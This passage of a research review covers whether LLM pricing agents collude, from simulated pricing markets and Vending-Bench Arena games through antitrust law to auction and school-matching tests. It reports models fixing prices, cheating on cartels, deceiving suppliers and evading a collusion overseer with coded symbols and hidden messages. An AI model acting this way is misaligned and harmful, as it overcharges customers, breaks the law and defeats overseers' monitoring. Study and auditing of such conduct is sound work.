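In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability version. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, or price indices of about 0.70 and 0.55, so a far more capable model still charged well above the Nash price. Its average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price, a gain of less than half the extra profit available to a monopolist.

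### Unequal sellers

Fish and colleagues mostly paired agents that used the same model in the same way. Real competitors differ, and Keppo and colleagues asked which differences matter. In theory both sellers must be patient enough, because a threat of later losses does not restrain a seller that cares only about today. Each must also be able to notice the other's cuts. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, the condition for keeping prices up becomes

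δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)]

When ρ is 1, this is the same condition as before. If the rival notices only half of all cuts, the required δ in the example above rises from 0.39 to 0.56.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, in ten runs per pairing. They then ran a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The percentages in the table compare each average price with the Nash price.

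| Pair | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| both consider only current profit | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| one patient, one not | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| both patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

Differences between sellers in patience and data lowered prices with both models. But with GPT-5-mini, even the unequal pairs charged more than a monopolist would, so customers gained little. These prices don't look like those of a competent cartel. At 2.31, each seller earns only about 7% more than at the Nash price, because so many customers stay away. Agents that cared only about current profit sold almost at cost, when they should have charged 1.47. Telling patient pairs to avoid collusion had a similar effect, lowering their price to 1.04, but companies have little reason to give that instruction.

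Other differences had mixed effects. DeepSeek-R1 and a Q-learning program never settled on a common price when paired, and their prices stayed 2 to 8% above the Nash price. A larger and a smaller DeepSeek model reached almost the same price as two models of equal size, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

Prices eventually fell as the number of sellers grew. Three patient agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63 and five charged about 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers because 1.51 is only 3% above 1.47, but 1.47 is the Nash price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a Nash price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so they still charged about 15% more than that. The price of 2.00 is also ambiguous. It is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but the agents may have chosen it because it is a round number or twice the cost.

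### What the agent sees, and who else uses the same model

Bichler and colleagues studied a market with stronger price competition, in which all customers buy from the cheaper seller and the Nash price is close to cost. They compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In the first, which is close to the method of Fish and colleagues, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full record of past prices, including the rival's. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even in this market. In the second, the agent reads a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigns a probability to each price on a fixed list, and a program draws prices using those probabilities. Pairs of these agents quickly ended up near the lowest prices on the list.

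The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers started from the high-price version in the logit game and changed one feature at a time. Replacing single prices with probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the record lowered prices most, although the size of the effect is uncertain with only five runs per variant. When agents had full records and saw the rival's prices, 96 to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6% when they saw only summaries of their own results. These results agree with Keppo and colleagues' finding on unequal data, and they mean that an auditor has to know what data a company feeds its model, as well as test the model and its instructions.

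The language model also couldn't keep its price high against a rival that learned quickly. Coin betting, a learning program that uses the other seller's prices, stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71% of the two sellers' joint profit. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods. But the language model agent that read summaries undercut slower learning programs and earned 71 to 72% of the joint profit in each of four pairings. A company may thus have good reason to adopt such an agent even if it never leads to high prices.

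Two sellers that take advice from the same language model may not need to watch each other to keep prices high. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. In the analysis, the language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its developer retrains it from time to time. Output fidelity measures how closely the model's recommendations follow that tendency. If fidelity is high, both sellers usually receive the same advice, so a seller advised to charge a high price is rarely undercut. Retraining on good results can then strengthen the tendency.

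Cao and Hu prove that there is a threshold in how consistent a model's answers are. Below it, the market always becomes competitive in the long run. Above it, the market can settle at either competitive or high prices, depending on the model's initial tendency. Developers often make a model's answers more consistent for good reasons, such as reliability, and may cross the threshold without knowing it. If the model starts on the high-price side, retraining it infrequently on large batches of data makes a high-price outcome more certain, because chance results average out. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the range. These results come from a simplified mathematical model of AI advice. Real sellers may give the same system different instructions or data and then receive different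 recommendations.

### An audit for punishment

High prices, correlated prices and notes expressing worry can all occur without enforcement. Tran and Yu therefore test directly how a rival would react to a price cut. They can do this because a simulated market, unlike a real one, can be run twice from the same point.

1. They copy a running market, including both agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers that will determine their next outputs.
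2. In the copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. The original continues undisturbed.
3. They compare the rival's next price in the copy with its price in the original.
4. They compare this reaction with the best response, the price change that would suit a rival interested only in current profit. They also add up whether the cut paid over the next few periods.

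Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the copy forces seller A down to 1.63. If seller B charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut and its response is 1. A seller interested only in current profit would also lower its price, but only by about 0.08, a response of 0.43. A response well above 0.43 is more than ordinary competition would produce.

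The demand formula shows why matching deters cuts. When both sellers charge 1.81, each earns 32.8 per period. A's cut to 1.63 raises its profit to 36.7, a gain of 3.9. In the next period A is back at 1.81 while B charges 1.63, and A earns 23.0, which is 9.8 less than before the cut. If B had stayed at 1.81, A would have kept its gain.

Tran and Yu also multiplied all prices and costs by ten. This is like changing from dollars to dimes, so a strategic agent should keep the same price index, while an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost will not. They also tested the audit on agents explicitly told to punish, and it detected the punishment. One weakness is that OpenAI's models do not reliably repeat their answers, even with the same random numbers. Without any forced cut, the two copies gave identical answers in only 23 to 45% of cases, compared with 94 to 98% for models run on the researchers'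 own computers. This makes the results for OpenAI's models less precise but does not bias them.

### What reinforcement learning teaches

Before training, the small open model Qwen3-0.6B charged several times the monopoly price and ignored its rival. Tran and Yu trained it with reinforcement learning against either a copy of itself or one of two fixed programs. The training method compares eight sessions that start alike and makes prices more likely if they led to more profit than the group's average. Afterwards, the researchers paired each trained agent with its own copy and forced a 10% price cut. The table gives the results of the first training run of each kind. The last column shows the gain or loss from the cut, in units of one period's Nash profit.

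| Rival in training | Price between copies | Response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own copy | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| cheater | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Training against a copy of itself (self-play) taught the agent to add a fixed 0.50 to its cost. The resulting price happened to be close to the Nash price, but the agent still added 0.50 when all other amounts were ten times as large. Cutting the price lost money only because the price was already near its most profitable level.

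The tit-for-tat program charges the agent's price from the previous period. Cutting the price against it raises the agent's profit for one period and lowers it in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price at twice its cost. But it had never faced a rival that cut prices first, so it had not learned to respond to one. When two copies of the agent competed, they earned 1.5 times the Nash profit, though either could have earned more by undercutting the other. A new competitor that tried different prices would soon have disrupted this high pricing.

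The cheating program charges the monopoly price but undercuts it by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. Against this rival, the agent learned to match price cuts. Two copies of this agent also charged twice their cost and earned almost exactly the same profit as the pair from tit-for-tat training, so nobody could have distinguished the two pairs by their prices and profits. But each copy now fully matched the other's price cut, and the cut lost money.

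This kind of enforcement was weak. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced it, two of them narrowly. When two copies from the first run were paired, a price cut of up to 5% was profitable even though the other copy matched it, but a 20% cut lost money. In two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

The agents could also punish cheating more strongly, by starting a price war. If an agent answers with a price well below both the Nash price and the cheater's own, the cheating program stops cheating for ten periods. This lowers the agent's profit at first, but over a training session it earns about 5% more than matching. The agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat, so training rarely had a chance to reward it. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tried it no more often. When Tran and Yu inserted a price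 war into one answer in ten, the agents learned to start them, but in three of four runs they did so only in circumstances like those in training, such as the first few periods of a session.

These results cover small models and fixed opponents, but they suggest that the danger depends more on which rivals an agent trains against than on training for profit. A company that trains its agent to cope with aggressive undercutting may produce one that enforces high prices when it competes with a copy of itself.

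### Models that follow instructions only

Most companies would use a finished model and write instructions for it, as Fish and colleagues did. Tran and Yu audited nine such pricing models and found clear punishment in one, GPT-5.2. Six open models given Tran and Yu's own instructions had price indices between 0.26 and 2.02, but most of these changed when all amounts were multiplied by ten. Two open models from OpenAI charged close to the Nash price when given Fish and colleagues' instructions.

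GPT-5.2 reacted very differently. After a 10% price cut, it lowered its own price by 1.01 times the cut, while the best response would have been 0.37 times. But it did not reliably reach cartel-like prices. Of eight sessions of 100 periods each, two settled at such prices, about 1.81 and 1.87. Another settled at 2.56, so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned less than they would have at the Nash price. In others, prices were low or still falling. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, a difference that could be due to chance. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs, the same model earned about 1.22 times the Nash profit.

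In the session that settled at 1.81, one agent wrote in its notes that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu restarted this session from its final state and forced several more price cuts, and the rival matched every one in full. They then kept the history and the notes but told the agents that only current profit counted. The rival's response fell to 0.40, about what a best response would be. With the same notes, then, the rival matched cuts in full only when future profit mattered, as we would expect if it was punishing them deliberately. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can enforce a high price without being told to, though it comes from one session that the researchers picked because its price was high.

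An agent's notes alone are a poor guide to whether it colludes. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but several open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, and did not retaliate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine models in a two-seller market and found no significant relation between how collusive their prices were and how faithfully their written reasoning reflected their pricing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 on the paper's index of collusiveness and GPT-5 scored 0.56, while all the open models had negative scores, which indicate fierce competition. The commercial models may therefore pose the greater risk, but this kind of index cannot show whether they would punish a price cut.

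### What would settle it in real markets

Companies already use generative AI to set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Airlines, which has announced that it does so for some domestic fares, but they say there is not yet enough public data on such systems to test for collusion. The closest evidence concerns older software. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations and found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits collusion better than a simple pricing error, which should also raise prices when only one station uses the software. But the study does not show how a station would have reacted to a price cut.

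A regulator cannot copy a real market, but Tran and Yu suggest two substitutes. One is to run the company's agent in a simulated replica of its market and force price cuts there. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the replica would need the same model, instructions, memory and data as the real system. It would also need a realistic rival, since an agent may match price cuts made by a copy of itself but behave differently against other software.

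The other substitute is a field experiment across similar markets. A petrol company could cut its price for a few days in a randomly chosen half of a group of comparable towns, then compare its rivals' prices there with their prices in the other half. Sales data would show how large a best response should be. The company would need to test cuts of different sizes and lengths, because some agents may ignore a small or brief cut but punish a lasting one. If rivals consistently lowered their prices by more than a best response and the cuts lost money for that reason, the high prices would be collusive in the economic sense, whether or not competition law covers agents that never made an agreement. If rivals hardly reacted, the company would have found a profitable lower price that it had reason to keep.

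Pricing systems that commit to a fixed rule would be easier to examine, because an auditor can read the rule and work out in advance how it will respond to a price cut. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models chose a complete pricing rule before a series of rounds began, instead of a new price in every period. The open model GLM-5, with its reasoning mode on, still reached higher prices than any other group in the experiment, including the human ones.

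## Do agents that can write to each other fix prices, and is that illegal?

The agents in those pricing experiments saw each other's prices but could not exchange messages. Many real agents can, since products such as Dots already send email. Sellers' agents that write to each other can explicitly agree on a price, as human cartels do. In simulated markets, some models have done this repeatedly, while others have refused. The law treats an agreed price very differently from a high price that nobody agreed on.

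### Messages between sellers in a double auction

In a continuous double auction, the format stock exchanges use, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and either can change their price at any time. Whenever a bid reaches an ask, that buyer and seller trade.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated such a market with five LLM agents buying an unnamed metal and five selling it. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, an agent can post one price and trade one lot. A program pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 give a price of $93.

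By convention, the researchers treat $90, which splits the gain evenly, as the competitive price. With as many buyers as sellers, everyone could trade at any price between $80 and $100, so a price slightly above $90 is not in itself a sign of collusion. Comparing sessions with different rules is more informative.

Sellers had instructions to maximize their company's profit. In most sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the others, with no suggestions about what to write. The table shows the results when all the sellers were OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives the approximate number of trades, out of a possible 150.

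| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could write to each other planned more coordination, and their asks became higher and more alike. But their trade prices rose by less than $3, which could be due to chance because there were only ten sessions of each kind. Their average profit was lower because buyers' agents turned down many of the high asks. Each lost trade also wasted $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. The sellers did turn more of their high asks into profit late in the sessions, so they might have benefited from a longer auction.

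In the sessions with an overseer, another model read the messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers knew this, and knew they could lose their trading licence for colluding. After a top score, the program limited their messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price change. One planned to "appear open to information sharing" without seeming to fix prices. Prices still fell clearly, to below their level in sessions without messages. The overseer sessions combined the warning with the five-character limit, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

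Pressure from management had a larger effect. A message from the CEO warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission any agent without healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96, and adding the overseer hardly changed them. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this may not all be collusion, since a seller judged on its average price has reason to hold out for a high one whatever the others do. Either way, a sales target in a company's instructions to an agent can cancel out a warning about the law in the same instructions.

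The choice of model also affected prices. Sellers running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet conceded to buyers more readily and sold at $88.63 on average, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 in the same set of sessions. Both models date from early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

### Vending-Bench Arena through 2026

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has tried newer models in a longer game, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Agents in the July games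 knew that their rivals were AIs, according to TechFeed, but human names concealed which models they were.

| 2026 | Model | Rivals | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | three, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | recruited all three rivals |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | the only model to propose it |
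| July | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | none |

Claude World, a website about the Claude models, reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals in February. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

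Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the lies to suppliers or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. In one case it considered whether an arrangement was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price.

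Its low earnings do not show that good conduct reduces profit, because it also made poor business decisions. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It also kept its price for a Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped, although customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option.

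The June games suggest the opposite. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5, which issued all the invitations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted some of them and also finished ahead of Fable 5. There were only five games, but in other business simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, which explains part of the difference, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

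### A price floor of $2.15

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Opus 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out within a couple of days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

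To illustrate the temptation, suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day, each has enough stock, and customers always buy the cheapest.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| all at $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, rivals at $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| all at $1.50 (price war) | $0 | $0 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the first day by cutting its price by a cent. If its rivals respond the next day by selling at cost, Sol earns $19.50 a day less than it would have under the agreement. Two days of price war would cancel the gain, and a week would leave Sol $98.40 worse off than if it had kept to the agreement.

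But the rivals also earn nothing during a price war, so they have reason to make peace quickly, and a seller that expects this can profit by cheating. The agents seem to have forgiven each other easily. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The sellers also know which day is the game's last, and no price war can follow it, so every seller gains by cheating on that day. Sellers who foresee this have less to lose by cheating the day before, and so on back to the start.

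TechFeed reports that Sol finished the July games with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A price of $2.14 is still 43% above what the sellers paid, so customers gain little from a cartel that fails in this way unless the cheating sets off further price cuts.

### Does a game with a profit-only goal invite cartels?

Vending-Bench has no real customers who could be harmed. Its agents are told to care only about their balance, and they can write to competitors. One could compare a model that fixes prices there to an honest person who bluffs at poker. Some of the models reasoned this way. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed messages about prices, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

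However, the instructions alone cannot explain the cartels, because models with the same goal behaved differently. In the June games, one model proposed cartels, another joined them and a third always refused. The models that colluded did not always think that being in a game made price-fixing acceptable. Fable 5 ruled it out as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and afterwards proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers.

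The change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is the largest so far. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. It had different rivals from Opus 5, none of which colluded, but the rejections show that it did not simply overlook the possibility. All three models in these games earned more on average than the July winner without forming a cartel, though they may just have been better at running a shop. All three also deceived suppliers, so they had not become honest in general.

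A model's reason for refusing to collude also matters, because one that refuses for fear of punishment may collude where it expects none. Opus 4.8 once declined because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. Some models may also collude only because they think nothing is real, and behave well when real customers pay. The Arena does not show how often either happens, but it does show that a company that tells an agent only to maximize profit cannot count on it to stay within the law. An explicit prohibition may help, as it did in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, and the British competition authority advises companies to consider one.

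### Why the law looks for an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. The owners have never spoken, but each keeps her price high because she knows the other would match any cut. As the American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962, a court that wanted to forbid this would have to order each owner to ignore what she knows about her rival, or set the price itself. If the owners instead agree by telephone not to cut prices, the court can forbid the agreement.

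US law therefore treats the two cases differently, even if drivers pay the same price in both. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn price-fixing among competitors without examining its effect on the market. If two managers had agreed to Sol's floor of $2.15, they would have broken the law even if one of them cheated a minute later. The GPT-5.2 agents that matched each other's price cuts in Tran and Yu's audit never exchanged a message. They could cost customers more than Sol's failed cartel did, but a prosecutor would have no agreement to point to.

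When LLM agents agree to fix prices, a further legal question is whose agreement it is. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, addressed this in a speech on May 14, 2026. *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the speech as the clearest preview yet of how the department will prosecute such conduct. It reports Glad's argument that liability depends on whether a person knowingly chose to use such a system and rely on it. On this view, a manager who has an agent arrange a cartel with competitors' agents is no better off legally than one who telephones the competitors. Ignorance of the law is no defence either, because the government has to prove only that the conduct was intentional.

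This covers managers who know what their agents are doing. The case in the Arena is harder because the owner asks only for profit and the agent proposes a cartel unprompted. Nobody has knowingly used the system to fix prices, at least until someone reads the messages and lets the agent continue. Glad warned that "The model did it" will not satisfy investigators, but stressed that he was not announcing a legal theory for bringing charges. A court could treat the agent like an employee, since a company usually has to answer for what its employees do at work.

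### Competitors that use the same model

Most of the court cases concern software that several competitors share. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel. The software company is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case against the property software company Yardi to go ahead under the per se rule. Other courts dismissed two similar cases about hotels, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim.

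Glad applies the same test to language models. Suppose two competitors give a model confidential data on their prices and capacity, and both follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would influence the other's recommendations, they may have formed a rim without speaking to each other. He adds that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could also become a hub if competing users knew this. But the test does not obviously cover the case that Cao and Hu analyse, in which two sellers who may not have shared any secrets receive the same high recommendation because the model tends to give it.

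Remedies have also focused on data. In November 2025 the Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old and may not report rental prices for areas smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies.

Some US states have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and makes it easier for plaintiffs to start such a case. It also bans coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Since December 2025, New York has restricted software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. Both laws were written for shared software, not for two separate agents that negotiate by email.

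### Parallel prices under British law

In the United Kingdom, the ban on cartels covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination between companies. According to *AI and collusion* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), pricing software that punishes price cuts falls under the ban only if the conduct amounts to one or the other. But the CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy weak competition without proving that the companies reached any understanding. Such an investigation could cover the petrol stations that don't communicate, and pricing agents like them.

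Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement between people has not made it legal. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do this. A company that breaks the UK ban on anticompetitive agreements can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Software leaves investigators more records than a conversation in a hotel does. Glad notes that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, and that engineers and product managers can become witnesses. In January 2026 his department paid its first whistleblower reward, a million dollars, in a case about rigged online car auctions. Agents' messages could be even better evidence, as long as they remain readable. But the CMA cites an experiment in which agents ordered not to share sensitive information learned to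 hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. The single symbols in the double auction were a crude step toward such hidden messages.

### Certifying agents before they trade

Fines come after customers have paid too much. A regulator could instead require agents to pass a certification test before they enter a market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that European rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to keep records of what the algorithms do. Such rules rely on an approved system behaving the same way until its owner changes it. But a language model may respond differently to the same input, and its provider may update it without the firm's involvement. US guidance for banks, revised in April 2026, does not cover agentic AI.

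The Arena results show how quickly a certificate could go out of date. Andon Labs reported fewer cartels with Opus 4.8 on May 28 and more with Fable 5 twelve days later. A single refusal would not be enough to pass, because Fable 5 both rejected and pursued price-fixing in one run. A useful test would use the company's real instructions, including any sales targets, and add a competitor that proposes a cartel. The tester would have to run it many times, and again whenever the model or the instructions changed. The test would also need forced price cuts, like those Tran and Yu used, to catch agents that keep prices high without writing to anyone.

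## Do language models bid and rank options as economic theory expects?

A market of agents can fail because of the agents' mistakes as well as price-fixing. Designers of second-price auctions count on bidders to recognize that a truthful bid is best, but many people in laboratory experiments don't. Researchers have run the same experiments on language models, in auctions, school admissions and trading. Newer models mostly avoid the mistakes older ones made in standard auctions, but they still make mistakes in some other kinds of market.

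### First-price logic in second-price auctions

Under first-price rules, bidders should bid less than their value, and how much less depends on their rivals. Suppose there are three bidders, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49, and the two rivals bid two-thirds of their values. The chance that a bid of b beats one rival is proportional to b, so the chance that it beats both is proportional to b². A bidder with value v then expects a profit proportional to

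(v − b) · b²

which is highest at b = 2v/3. Bidding two-thirds of the value is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A bidder who values the item at 30 should bid 20 under first-price rules, but 30 under second-price rules.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that four older models hardly distinguished between first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, and second-price auctions, where they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o, for example, bid 82% of its value under first-price rules and 88% under second-price rules. In second-price auctions with three bidders and values up to $49, all four models bid too little on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Google's open model Gemma 3. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense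 only in a first-price auction. When a plan named an amount, the actual bid was less than a dollar away on average, so the low bids came from the models' strategy rather than from arithmetic errors.

People tend to bid too high in second-price auctions. In a 1993 experiment by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with such experiments in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. But among GPT-4o's bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% were too low. The table shows the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are estimates, because the original studies published only summary statistics.

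| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| people | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only model in the table that reasons at length before it answers, made almost no errors in these auctions, where each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate of that value. Suppose an oil field is worth 25 million dollars, and three companies have estimates that may be up to 20 million too high or too low. The highest of the three will be about 10 million too high on average. A company that bids according to its own estimate will therefore tend to win when it has overestimated the field, which economists call the winner's curse.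 In common-value auctions, GPT-5-mini was 30% off the benchmark under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, compared with 48% and 18% for people. There were only 30 bids of each kind, but they suggest that the model did not fully allow for the fact that if it wins, the other bidders probably had lower estimates.

### Making truthful bidding easier

Zhu and colleagues also tested ways to help the older models, including an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. The result is the same as in a second-price auction, but the best strategy is easier to see. At a price of $20, a bidder who values the item at $30 gets nothing by leaving and cannot lose money by staying until $30, whatever the others do. With the clock, Gemma's average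 error fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and no model's average error was above $1.20.

Explaining the rule better also helped. Adding a text that included the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" reduced the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.95, although none of the 600 plans written with it repeated the idea. Encouraging models to think about their rivals' bids made them bid worse, and so did telling them to be risk-averse, which raised the average distance to $4.71. A truthful bid is best in this auction even for a cautious bidder, so a user who tells an agent to be careful may miss good purchases without avoiding any risk.

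Newer models needed none of this help. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed their values by only three cents on average. Two of these models were confused when the same auction was described differently, with the winner paying a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, missed it by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, and bid two-thirds of its value. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

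Sonnet 5 could do the mathematics but misidentified the auction. Models are trained on many textbook descriptions of auctions, but real marketplaces seldom word their rules that way. An agent that bids 20 for an item worth 30 to its user will lose to any rival who bids between 20 and 30.

### Two ways to assign school places

Many things people compete for, such as places at public schools, have no price. Students rank the schools, the schools rank the students, and a rule uses both sets of rankings to assign places. Deferred acceptance, the rule in the earlier job-market example, keeps acceptances provisional until the end. The Boston rule, which that city's public schools once used, makes each acceptance final immediately.

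Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. Student 1 has the highest priority at A, and student 2 has priority over student 3 at B.

If everyone is truthful under the Boston rule, students 1 and 2 apply to A, which takes student 1. Student 3 applies to B and gets its only seat. Student 2 then applies to B, which is full, and ends up at C despite having priority over student 3 at B. Student 2 would have won that seat by listing B first.

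Deferred acceptance begins with the same applications, but B holds student 3 only provisionally. When A rejects student 2, student 2 applies to B, which drops student 3. Student 3 then applies to A, but A keeps student 1, so student 3 goes to C.

| Rule | Student 2's list | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | A, B, C (truthful) | A | C | B |
| Boston | B, A, C | A | B | C |
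| deferred acceptance | A, B, C (truthful) | A | B | C |

Under deferred acceptance, student 2 can list A first without risking the seat at B. Listing B first would gain nothing, and student 2 would miss out on the seat at A if student 1 moved away. Under the Boston rule, families have an advantage if they know how the rule works and can guess where others will apply.

Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for students, so an agent that submits a false ranking has made a mistake, whereas under the Boston rule a false ranking may be a good strategy. The four older models that Zhu and colleagues tested put about 4% of school pairs in the wrong order under deferred acceptance. An explanation that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced this to 0.2%.

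### Truthful rankings by agents and people

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) is the broadest test. They tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets where five agents applied for five places. They presented the markets as hiring, high-school admission or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy to find as possible.

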